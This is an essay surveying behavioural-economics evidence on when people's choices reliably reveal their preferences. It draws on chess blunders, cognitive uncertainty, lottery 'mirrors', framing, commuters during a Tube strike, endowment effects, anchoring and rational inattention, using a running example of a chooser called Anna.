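P(blunder) = b / (c · (n − b) + b)

The formula describes a player who is c times as likely to pick any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When a tenth of the available moves are blunders, the formula gives amateurs an error rate of 0.7%. When nine tenths are blunders, it gives an error rate of 38% for amateurs and 8% for tournament players.

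This is close to the noisily rational model. If every sound move is worth one unit more than every blunder, then c = exp(β), and β is about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the tournament players. Each group's β is the same in easy and hard positions. On this account, people blunder less in easy positions because there are fewer possible blunders, not because they think better. That is enough for the proposal, which requires only that choices in the trusted domain have low regret.

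Some positions don't fit the formula, including several common ones in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker players. In the examples given, the player to move could force a win and could not lose, so had no strategic reason to give the win away. Random slips cannot explain this pattern, because stronger players make fewer of them. Whatever the cause, an observer who trusted stronger players' choices in these positions would do worse than one who trusted weaker players' choices.

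It is also hard to tell by looking whether a position is simple. All of these positions have at most six pieces, and even the best players in the world get some of them wrong. Players generally blundered more in positions with only one sound move, although that move can be obvious, as when there is only one way to recapture a piece. They blundered more still when there were many other moves to choose from. Players also blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on, even in the same position, which suggests that they took their time when they did not know what to do.

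Anderson and his co-authors needed the solution to each position to calculate b/n. Nobody has a table of solutions for pension choices, and an adviser who had one would not need to study Anna's choices. Economists have therefore tried asking people how hard they find a decision.

### Asking people how sure they are

Cognitive uncertainty is a person's own estimate of the chance that the decision she just made is not her best one, given her preferences and what she knows. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber developed the measure in work on gambles and beliefs. Enke, Graeber and colleagues then applied it in *Behavioral Attenuation* (2025), which reports 30 experiments with about 8,200 participants on topics such as saving, work, voting and gifts to strangers. In each experiment they varied one number, such as a wage or interest rate, usually over eleven rounds. After each decision, participants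 said how certain they were that it was their best.

Although each decision depended mainly on a single number, participants in every experiment reported some uncertainty about most of their decisions. In 28 of the 30 experiments, they responded less to the number when they were less certain. On average, responses were 33% weaker at an uncertainty of 50% than at zero. They were 87% weaker in the experiment where participants chose how many work tasks to do at a given rate of pay. Enke and his co-authors call this behavioural attenuation. Differences between confident and unconfident people explain only part of it, because the same person also responds less in rounds where they are less sure.

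Their model says that an uncertain person falls back towards some middling answer:

average decision = λ · (best decision) + (1 − λ) · (starting point)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as uncertainty rises. Suppose it would be best for Anna to do 4 tasks at a low wage and 16 at a high one, and she has a vague idea that 10 is about right. If λ is ⅔, she will do 6 and 14. An observer who assumes that both decisions are best for her will conclude that pay matters less to her than it does. This error is systematic, so watching her for longer won't remove it.

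Eight of the experiments had correct answers, so people's reported uncertainty could be compared with their actual errors. Participants who reported more uncertainty made larger mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.31 across individual decisions. When Enke and colleagues compared versions of the same problem, the correlation between typical uncertainty and typical error was 0.68. Reported uncertainty is therefore a better guide to which problems are hard than to which decisions are bad.

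They also found that decisions become easy at what they call simple points, where part of the problem disappears. For example, at a wage of zero, Anna has no pay to weigh against her effort. In most of the experiments, the typical participant reported no uncertainty at such a point, and uncertainty grew with distance from it.

People reveal little about their values at simple points. Almost anyone who finds a task dull will decline to do it for nothing, so a refusal doesn't reveal whether she would do it for a penny or only for a pound. If Anna prefers £200 next month to £100 today, the choice may be easy for her, but an observer learns only that she would wait a month to double her money. To advise her on a pension, the observer needs to know how much extra she requires for waiting, which is easiest to infer from choices between options she values almost equally. Enke and his co-authors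 report that decisions are still fairly easy close to a simple point, so an observer could collect many easy choices and narrow the range of amounts she might require from both ends. But she is likely to be least sure of her answers in the middle of that range, where they would be most useful.

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on using low confidence as a measure of poor decisions. The researchers asked 600 people why they had been less than fully confident in some of their choices. In half of the choices that involved risk, a leading reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which is true of gambles in general and doesn't imply a poor decision. Only 22% of these risky choices had a leading reason that implied a possible flaw in the person's own thinking, such as not having understood the options, compared with 52% of choices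 without risk. The figure for risky choices was 38% when the researchers repeated the exercise with a question and a comprehension check taken from Enke's group. Discarding every low-confidence choice would exclude many deliberate gambles and make people seem more averse to risk than they are.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

The third way to measure complexity is to build a version of the problem that has a correct answer. Oprea did this for lotteries, where economists know of several anomalies, or regular patterns of choice that conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. People tend to pay more than a lottery's average payout when the chance of winning is small, and less when it is large. With losses, the pattern reverses. People also demand much more than a dollar of possible gain to accept a dollar of possible loss. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman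 and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, describes these patterns. Many economists have interpreted them as tastes, namely a dislike of losses and a tendency to treat small chances as if they were larger.

Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 were empty. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one randomly chosen box, and so had a 10% chance of $25. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, the person received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. A mirror has no risk, so attitudes to risk can't justify valuing this one at anything other than $2.50. Oprea measured how much a person valued each set by offering choices between the boxes and rising fixed sums, and noting where the person switched from the boxes to the fixed sum.

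The 184 people in the main experiment overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. The pattern for small and large chances was on average 97% as strong in mirrors, which carry no risk, as in lotteries, and the apparent aversion to losses was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Tastes about risk would produce the patterns only in lotteries, and just 14% of participants behaved that way.

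Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour is a response to complexity and reveals little about what people want. People made similar errors when the arithmetic was easier, with 4 boxes instead of 100. He suggests that the effort lies in setting up the problem, and that many people decide at the outset to make a rough guess. A choice that needs little calculation is therefore not necessarily simple in the sense the proposal needs. Telling people the average payout would make a mirror trivial, because the average is the answer, but with a lottery they would still have to work out how much they mind the risk.

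If Oprea is right, an observer should disregard valuations of this kind and look for simpler choices between the same goods. If an anomaly disappears in the simpler choice, complexity probably caused it, and the simpler choice is better evidence of what the person values. If the anomaly remains, it may reflect what the person values or a bias that simplifying the choice can't remove.

### The dispute over Oprea's experiment

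Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Uri Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Carelessness can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, because someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will usually value the 10% chance too high and the 90% chance too low. It would affect answers about both lotteries and mirrors, so it could also produce the correlation between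 them.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the critics got their result by switching from the mean to the median. Even among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of mirrors departed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with lottery valuations was about as strong as before. He also argued that the questions were meant to teach the rules. People had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and their error rate on the mirrors fell by more than half between the first question and the last. In his view, early errors mostly reflected low effort. He added that he had never claimed people treat lotteries and mirrors identically.

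Both sides can be right about the numbers, because if at least half of the careful participants value a mirror correctly and most of the others err in the same direction, the median is correct and the mean is not. They disagree mainly about what to call the errors. When people find a question too tiresome to answer properly, Simonsohn calls the result measurement error and Oprea calls it a response to complexity. Either way, an observer who wants to know what people value should distrust those answers. The critics' better argument is that most participants who understood the rules valued the mirrors correctly but still departed from the average payout in lotteries, so confusion about the rules does not explain everything they did with risk.

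### Two options at a time

Simonsohn compares valuing Oprea's boxes to running with a brick on top of a heavy backpack. To learn what the brick does, the backpack should be empty, and a plain choice between two options comes close to that. Early results with such choices conflicted. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors much as they chose between lotteries. George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences between the two.

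Bernheim and colleagues ran the largest test, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions over several experiments. In a typical risky choice, a person could have $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30. A second version multiplied both chances by a fifth, giving a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. According to the standard theory, a person should make the same choice both times. Writing R($23) for the value she places on $23, and counting nothing as zero, she should take the safer option in the first case if

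R($23) > 0.8 · R($30)

and in the second if

0.2 · R($23) > 0.16 · R($30),

which is the same condition. In practice, people favour the safer option more when it is certain. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

The researchers also wrote riskless versions, in which each option paid a fixed sum that people had to work out from a formula. In the main experiment, one group made all their choices before filling in tables showing what each option would pay. Their riskless choices looked much like their risky ones, as Oprea would predict. When one option was certain, people chose it 76% of the time. In the riskless version, they chose the corresponding option 64% of the time, although it paid more in only half of the tasks. The common ratio effect was 17 percentage points with risk, and its riskless counterpart was 14.

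Other participants filled in the table just before each choice, which made them look at what they were choosing. Their error rate in riskless choices was 11%, compared with 24% in the first group, and the resemblance to prospect theory mostly disappeared. In risky choices, the tables made almost no difference. People still took the certain option 74% of the time, and the common ratio effect was still 15 points, and no weaker among those who had filled in their tables correctly. The researchers conclude that people had often made the "risky" pattern of errors in riskless tasks because they mistook those tasks for risky ones.

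This is good evidence that complexity does not explain these two anomalies, the preference for certainty over small gambles and the common ratio effect. It is weaker evidence about how people price losses and small chances, which Oprea studied. It also doesn't prove that people chose well. About a quarter of the errors in riskless choices came from people who had filled in the tables correctly and then picked the smaller of two fixed sums. When only one of the two options needed calculating, people who made this error tended to avoid that option, perhaps because they did not trust their own arithmetic. With two options, no risk and the answer written in front of them, people still chose wrongly about 3% of the time. That error rate is low enough for the proposal, but people reached it only after being required to write down what each option would pay, which they don't normally do for everyday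 choices.

### Anomalies that survive simplicity

The best-known effect of wording on choice also occurs in a very simple setting, with only two options and easy arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first programme, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes are the same in both versions, but most people prefer the first when they read about lives saved and the second when they read about deaths. Carelessness cannot explain the reversal, because random answers would push both results towards an even split.

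*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports that wording still affects risky choices when the descriptions are complete. This addresses the objection that the two versions are not the same because "200 will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400.

As with Anna's two pension rules, an observer who trusts both choices can't use them to rank the options. Both versions are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to discard either choice.

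The common ratio effect also persists in simple choices, and it conflicts with any reward function that scores only sums of money. Yet many people would judge it differently from the framing effect. Someone might reasonably care about certainty for its own sake, for instance because she sleeps better when nothing is left to chance, and the observer should then count certainty among the outcomes. It is much harder to believe that anyone wants the fate of 600 people to depend on whether a form says "saved" or "die". Simplifying the choices does not reveal this difference, because the difference depends on a further normative assumption about what people can sensibly value.

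Default effects are harder to classify. Anna's pension form is very simple if we count options, since it has two and needs one signature, but its consequences last forty years. If she keeps the default because she can't work out those consequences, complexity is the cause, and she should rely on the default less once someone has explained them. An explanation would make little difference if she keeps it because she takes it as her employer's advice, or because she puts off all paperwork. Behavioural attenuation doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Enke and colleagues studied people who respond too little to things that matter, and they say their results do not cover overreactions to things that don't matter.

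Suppose a default sways Anna even when she is choosing between two familiar sandwiches and knows all the consequences. The most likely reason is that she hardly cares which one she gets. Either choice would then count as near-rational, because she would lose almost nothing by her own values, but an observer would be wrong to infer from it that she prefers that sandwich.

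## Does practice make choices more rational?

Practice can make a choice more trustworthy, because someone who does a thing often has many chances to notice and correct her mistakes. But counting how often a person faces a decision, as Bernheim and Rangel's "index of familiarity" would, doesn't measure how much she has learned from it. If Anna takes the same route to work five hundred times, she learns how long that route takes, but she may know no more about the other routes than she did after the first trip.

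### What commuters learned from a strike

A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 pushed many people onto new routes. In *The upside of London Tube strikes*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied more than 17,000 commuters who had used the network on every ordinary working morning in a four-week period and on at least one morning of the strike. Before the strike, the commuters made their usual journey about 84% of the time. Afterwards, that share fell by 5.7 percentage points more among those who had left their usual journey during the strike than among the rest. The researchers put the share who stuck with their new routes at around one in 20.

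The Underground map was an obvious source of error for these commuters. It shows how stations connect but not how far apart they are, and distances on the map correlate only 0.22 with real distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are 260 metres apart, yet many people pay for the 20-second ride. Larcom and colleagues found that the strike changed behaviour more among people who lived where the map is more distorted. We would expect this if they were correcting false beliefs about distance, but it is harder to explain if they had simply grown bored with their old route or formed a new habit in two days. One commuter who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf tried starting from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two starting stations for a while afterwards, and then settled on Elverson Road.

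The time people risk losing by trying a new route is usually small compared with the time they could save, though the risk of being late might be a good reason not to explore. Suppose Anna thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that another route would save her four minutes a morning, and that she will lose ten minutes trying it if it turns out to be no better. Over 200 working mornings, a better route would save 800 minutes, so her expected gain is 80 minutes and her expected loss is 9. Larcom and colleagues conclude that the drawbacks of searching are unlikely to fully explain why people had not found better routes.

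One in 20 is a small share, and someone who saved only a few minutes had already been choosing near-rationally. But the true share is probably higher, because commuters had only two days to try the alternatives, on crowded lines with fewer trains. Errors caused by a misleading map also differ from random ones. If Anna takes a longer route because it looks short on the map, an observer who knows the real distances will conclude that she doesn't much mind spending time on trains, and watching her for another year would make the observer more confident of this.

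### When experience teaches

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions in seconds, had long disagreed about intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting judgements that come from practice. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can see reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn these connections, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Chess players and experienced fire commanders meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, however long they have practised. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets these conditions, because people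 can also feel sure of themselves in an irregular environment.

Another psychologist, Robin Hogarth, distinguished between kind learning environments, where people get accurate and complete feedback, and wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn gave the example of a busy waiter who believes that well-dressed customers leave better tips. He gives them better service, and they do leave better tips. Every evening seems to confirm his belief, because he never sees what the other customers would have left for the same service. Commuting is far more regular than waiting tables, but it is wicked in the same way, since commuters don't see how their other options would have turned out.

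Hogarth later defined a learning environment as "kind" when it matches the setting in which people use what they have learned, and "wicked" when it does not. By this definition, years of buying lunch are a kind environment for learning to buy lunch, but may be a wicked one for learning to choose a pension.

The same choice can also be kind in one respect and wicked in another. Anna has eaten many sandwiches and knew within minutes whether she liked each one. She gets no such feedback about what they will do to her heart at seventy. Suppose she values a lunch according to

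R = taste − w · (harm to health),

where w is how much she cares about her health. If she believes that cheese does half as much harm as it really does, she will put up with twice as much harm for a given amount of taste. An observer who assumes that she knows the facts will then estimate w at half its true size. The observer could still learn from her lunches which of two equally healthy sandwiches she likes better. Whether a choice is trustworthy therefore depends on what the observer wants to learn from it.

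Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern skill at reaching a goal that everyone can identify. A fire commander succeeds when the fire goes out and nobody is hurt. Practice can teach Anna what a sandwich will taste like and, with good medical feedback, what it will do to her heart. It is less clear that practice could teach her how much she should value her heart's health relative to the pleasure of eating the sandwich.

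### The discovered preference hypothesis

The economist Charles Plott thought that people do learn what they want in this way, and he called this idea the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Plott, each person has coherent preferences but does not always act on them. When a task is unfamiliar, many kinds of bias can influence people's choices. With enough incentive and experience, they make considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. Plott wrote that people come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano, *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, 2008).

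The game theorist Ken Binmore defended a similar position in *Why experiment in economics?* (1999). He argued that we should expect economic theory to predict behaviour in a laboratory only if the problem is simple and looks simple to the people facing it, the incentives are adequate, and there is enough time to adjust by trial and error. He compared testing the theory without these conditions to testing chemistry with dirty test tubes. He accepted that we should not expect the theory to work outside the laboratory either when these conditions fail. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, treats Binmore's argument as essentially the same as Plott's. But they differ in a way that matters for the proposal, because someone can accept Binmore's conditions for when behaviour will fit the theory without believing that people's preferences existed before the practice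 began.

Plott's hypothesis is close to the proposal's first premise, applied to familiar situations. If it is correct, an observer should ignore a person's early choices and learn from the later ones.

Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes, as if rational choices needed no explanation. He compared this with the study of eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign that something is far away. The same habit helps them judge distances accurately in clear weather, so a theory that explained only the errors in fog would leave out how people see well the rest of the time. Similarly, Anna's everyday choices may turn out well because some rule of thumb happens to suit her usual surroundings. An observer would then be learning about the rule, and might wrongly assume that she would want it followed elsewhere.

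The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, Gijs van de Kuilen asked people to choose repeatedly between gambles and measured how they weighed the probabilities. Their weighting moved closer to what the standard theory requires when they saw the result of each gamble straight after choosing, but not when they chose repeatedly without seeing the results. This supports Plott, and it also suggests that repetition has little effect without feedback.

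In *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2009) studied two anomalies in repeated markets. One was that people ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. This gap shrank with experience, as Plott would predict. The other was preference reversal, which typically occurs when someone chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but puts a higher price on the unlikely one. It did not decay in the same way. Sugden recalls that in a series of such experiments, people with repeated experience of a task and money at stake often still violated the standard theory.

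### Traders and the things they own

The best-known evidence that experience removes an anomaly comes from collectors of sports memorabilia. In many experiments, people become reluctant to part with an object as soon as they own it, even if they received it by chance. Economists call this the endowment effect. John List tested it at a sports card show by giving each person one of two collectable items at random and offering to exchange it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should have wanted to swap. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), List reported that about 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with about 23% of ordinary collectors. Collectors who traded at least six times a month showed no significant endowment effect. List later repeated the test with mugs and chocolate bars. Dealers again swapped nearly half the time, so their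 trading experience appeared to carry over to goods they didn't deal in.

People who part with things easily may be more likely to become dealers. A later experiment by List, Ali Hortaçsu and colleagues addressed this possibility. According to PsyPost, the researchers gave people with no trading experience incentives to trade on eBay for two months, and the participants' endowment effect shrank. Trading experience therefore seems to cause at least some of the difference.

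Practice does not always remove the endowment effect entirely. When too many people apply for shares in some Indian companies, a lottery decides who gets them. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2016), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, used data on 1.5 million investors in these lotteries. Winners were significantly more likely than losers to hold the shares one month, six months and two years later, although the losers could have bought them on the market. The effect was smaller among investors with more experience of such offerings, but it remained among very experienced ones. Investors get prompt feedback about prices, but little about whether holding a share was a mistake, because prices rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to that decision.

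It is also unclear what the sports card dealers had learned. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the 'Endowment Effect'* (2010), Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard suggested that people who are new to trading are held back more by wariness of the exchange itself than by doubt about which object they prefer. Participants who were required to trade away what they owned in a series of exchanges were no longer reluctant to trade in a later test. People who avoid trading can't discover that it is harmless, and Engelmann and Hollard doubt that ordinary markets give them enough incentive to find out.

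If wariness is the cause, a novice's refusal to swap shows little about which object she prefers, and an observer should trust the experienced trader's choices instead. But PsyPost reports that brain scans in the eBay study led the researchers to propose that experience reduces the emotional pain of selling. A novice who keeps a mug to avoid real pain is not making a mistake. On this account, two months of trading changed how much people minded losing things, rather than helping them find out what they had wanted all along.

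### Following the price

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, gave the name "shaping" to the idea that experience changes preferences. People may enter a market with only a vague idea of what something is worth to them, and move towards whatever price they see there. Their choices then become more orderly with practice, as Plott would predict, but for a different reason. Tufano describes the simplest form of shaping with the formula

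new bid = old bid + θ · (last price − old bid),

where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose Anna will do an unpleasant task for £1, and θ is ½. If the going price is 40p, her next three bids will be 70p, 55p and about 48p. If she had joined a market where the price was £1.60, they would have been £1.30, £1.45 and about £1.53. Watching only her later bids, an observer would see a settled preference in either market, and would have no sign that it depended on which one she had joined.

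Tufano tested this with 200 students and a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. The experimenters randomly assigned the students to small groups, and everyone then tasted a sample. In each of six rounds, the students bid by stating the payments for which they would and would not drink 60 millilitres. The middle bid in the group became the price, and everyone who had bid less drank the mixture and received that price. Nobody could resell the drink, and everyone had tasted it, so other people's bids contained no useful information about how much a student would dislike it.

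If students are discovering their preferences, the groups' average bids should stay similar, because students were assigned to groups at random. If prices are shaping their bids, the bids should become more alike within each group and less alike between groups. Differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first round, about what chance would produce, and 57% by the sixth.

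The result is strong evidence of shaping in these markets, but findings from other studies differ on how widely it occurs. *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) found that people's valuations changed when the experimenters changed the prices they expected or saw. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) also tested for a tendency to follow prices and, by Tufano's account, found no significant evidence of it. People also know much less about what a glass of vinegar and Lucozade is worth to them than about what their usual lunch is worth, so six rounds with the drink are better evidence of how people behave when something is new to them than of how they behave after ten years of experience.

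### Consistent choices with an arbitrary starting point

Prices are at least set by other people who want the same thing, but a meaningless number can have a similar effect. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Either answer might lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer carefully. The fifth of the students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet over 95% valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, whatever their numbers.

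Ariely and his co-authors suggest that people often have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Suppose Anna would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If someone offers her the average wine for $25, she could reasonably say yes or no. Once she says yes, she has to value the rare wine at more than $25 too, and she makes later decisions to fit. Her choices are then consistent, and a reward function can fit them perfectly, but the amounts in it depend on how she happened to answer the first offer.

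The researchers also tested whether experience weakens the effect. They played 132 people an unpleasant high-pitched tone for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the tone again for various lengths of time. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for an average of 40 cents, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer tones, so each group's answers looked reasonable on their own. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

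The gap also persisted when people bid against each other. In an auction for the same tones, with starting questions of 10 cents and a dollar, people in the low groups earned an average of 8 cents per sound and those in the high groups earned 59 cents. Bids within each group became more alike, around a level that depended on the starting question. Tufano later found the same pattern with vinegar, although his own starting number had no significant effect. He suspects this was because he gave people a list of yes-or-no questions instead of asking them to name a price. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the original manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects with common goods and none with lotteries. The threefold difference in the price of the keyboard is therefore not a good estimate of how arbitrary everyday valuations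 are.

One result in the original paper also suggests that the starting numbers affected how people priced the tone but not how unpleasant they found it. In a version with longer tones, people with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and people with low numbers asked for $3.55. But when they ranked the tone against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the two groups placed it in much the same position. An observer might therefore trust people's rankings of familiar things more than the prices they put on them. For a pension, though, the observer needs to know how much money a person would give up now for money later, which a ranking of lunches or noises does not show.

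### Habits that people regret

A person who smokes 20 cigarettes a day for 20 years smokes about 146,000 of them. Few choices are so familiar or so widely regretted. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed smokers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004). About nine in ten agreed that they would not have started if they had to do it over again.

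Smoking does not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The relief from a cigarette comes within seconds, so smokers reliably learn that smoking relieves a craving. Illness may come decades later or not at all, and no single cigarette makes a noticeable difference. An observer who trusted the choice because it was familiar would conclude, correctly, that smokers value relief and, perhaps wrongly, that they care little about their health.

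A defender of the proposal could point out that these smokers regretted starting, and that they started with no practice. For someone already addicted, the next cigarette may be the best choice available, because going without is so unpleasant. This explanation is consistent with the claim that practised choices have low regret, but it makes those choices less useful as a guide for advice. The smoker's cravings come partly from the cigarettes she has already smoked, so learning what she wants now would not tell an adviser what to recommend to someone deciding whether to start, or to the smoker if she asked for help with quitting.

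The same conflict appears in snacking, which involves no comparable addiction for most people. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. When the time came, the workers could change their minds, and many who had chosen a healthy snack took an unhealthy one, even though they had been eating snacks all their lives. In an email exchange that Sugden published, Kahneman argued that people often know which of their conflicting choices better expresses their "true self", and that for many of us the true self eats fewer sweets. Sugden doubts that people think in these terms as consistently as Kahneman supposed. Someone who regrets a biscuit at bedtime is no longer hungry, and may have forgotten how much she wanted it at four o'clock. Her regret is evidence about what she values, but trusting it over her choice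 requires a normative assumption of its own.

### Ordinary cases in moral philosophy

Some philosophers make a similar distinction between familiar and unfamiliar moral judgements. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery argues that people's judgements about the imaginary cases philosophers use are often unreliable, although their judgements in everyday life are generally good enough. Two of his reasons are that the imaginary cases are unusual and that they separate features that normally go together. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. In ordinary life, violence against an innocent person nearly always does more harm than good, so people seldom have to decide whether the violence or the total harm matters more. In the footbridge case they do, and Machery thinks their usual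 ways of judging give them little guidance. He recommends that philosophers suspend judgement about such cases.

Timothy Williamson has defended the use of imaginary cases by arguing that people judge them with the same abilities they use to think about what would happen in everyday life. People use these abilities when they plan a journey or wonder whether a remark would have hurt a friend. On this view, we have no separate faculty for philosophy that we could distrust while trusting the rest. The strangeness of a case can be a reason for caution about a particular judgement, but it doesn't show that a whole class of judgements is unreliable.

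Familiarity does not guarantee good moral judgement either. In societies with slavery, people routinely judged that one person could own another. Slave owners had plenty of practice at this judgement, but the feedback they took seriously came largely from people who agreed with them. Waiting at tables, in Einhorn and Hogarth's example, is a "wicked" learning environment for much the same reason, since a person's own behaviour helps determine what evidence he sees.

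Machery's point about features that go together is also a problem for anyone who relies only on ordinary cases. Philosophers invented the footbridge case because ordinary cases do not show whether people object to violence itself or to the harm it usually does. The same problem arises if Anna's usual train is both the fastest and the emptiest. Practice may make her very good at choosing it, but she never has to decide how much speed she would give up for a seat.

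## Do low stakes make choices more or less trustworthy?

Anna's choice of train is low-stakes as well as familiar, because a bad journey means only a short delay or having to stand. Bernheim and Rangel did not list low stakes as a mark of a trustworthy choice. Low stakes could make a choice more or less trustworthy, and there is a good argument for each view.

When little depends on a choice, people have no reason to panic and little to gain by hiding what they want. Someone buying a house may lie awake worrying about the mortgage and pretend not to like the kitchen to get a lower price. Hardly anyone does either when buying a sandwich. Rawls wanted his judges to have nothing to fear or gain from their verdicts for much the same reason. But a person with little to lose also has little reason to pay attention. She may take whatever is nearest, in which case her choice reflects where the shop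 put things rather than what she prefers.

### When comparing is not worth the effort

Economists call their theory of this second possibility rational inattention. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt write in *Rational Inattention* (2021) that people can't take in all the available information but can choose what to attend to, and that they weigh the benefit of better decisions against the mental effort of making them.

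Suppose Anna wants a jar of pasta sauce from a long shelf. Each jar is worth between nothing and £1 more to her than it costs, with every amount equally likely, and she would pay 5p to avoid the effort of reading a label. She is holding a jar worth v pounds. The next jar is better with probability 1 − v, and if it is better, the difference is (1 − v)/2 on average. So

expected gain from reading one more label = (1 − v)² / 2.

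If her jar is worth 50p, the expected gain is 12.5p and she reads on. If it is worth 80p, the expected gain is 2p and she stops. The break-even point is about 68p, so she takes the first jar worth more than that, even if the one beside it is worth 95p. The same calculation for cheaper and dearer goods, with labels that are just as tiresome to read, gives these results:

| Goods | Worth to Anna, beyond the price | She takes | Average shortfall from the best possible | Shortfall as a share of what is at stake |
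|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tins of tomatoes | 0 to 8p | the first tin | 4p | 50% |
| Jars of sauce | 0 to £1 | the first worth over 68p | 16p | 16% |
| Bottles of wine | 0 to £10 | the first worth over £9 | 50p | 5% |

Anna loses least money on the tomatoes, but her choice of tin says nothing about which one she would like best.

The proposal's first premise is too weak if "near-rational" means having a regret below some fixed amount ε. Every choice between options that differ by less than ε would then be near-rational, even if someone tossed a coin or always took the worst tin. The reversed pair, which gives Anna the opposite of her real values, would fit the premise as well as the sensible account does. To exclude it, an observer has to require regret that is small compared with what is at stake, and by that measure Anna does worst when the stakes are lowest.

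In the full theory, people also choose how closely to look. When two options seem equally good beforehand, and attention has the cost that economists usually assume, the result is

P(a) ∝ exp(value of a / λ),

where λ is the cost of attention. This is the noisily rational model with β = 1/λ. Low stakes then only add noise, and an observer can average out the noise by watching more purchases.

Observing more purchases doesn't help if one option looks better in advance. Suppose Anna thinks a well-known brand is probably better than its rival, and her loss from choosing the worse one would equal λ. The model implies that she won't look at the labels once she is more than 73% sure. If the loss were three times as large, she would look unless she was more than 95% sure. So at low stakes she might choose the well-known brand every time in a hundred purchases, even though there is a one-in-four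 chance that she would like the other better. An observer who assumed that her errors were random would infer a strong preference. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from the general difficulty that ordinary data on choices mix what people value with what they perceive.

A refusal can be just as misleading. Spears (2009), in *Bounded Rationality as Deliberation Costs*, tested a model in which thinking about a purchase takes effort. The model predicts that removing this effort will increase sales at a higher price but make no difference at a lower one, and a pricing experiment in India supported it. If the model is right, some people who turn down the more expensive product would have bought it if thinking it over had taken no effort.

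### What higher stakes improve

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn. Most often, average performance did not change, which suggests that inattention does not cause most mistakes. If it did, higher pay for getting things right should have removed them. Money helped mainly with tasks where extra effort improves results, such as clerical work, easy problems and memory. In one study, people paid for each correct answer recalled 12.0 of 28 accounting procedures, compared with 9.8 for those paid a flat fee, but they were hardly better at recognising procedures on a list.

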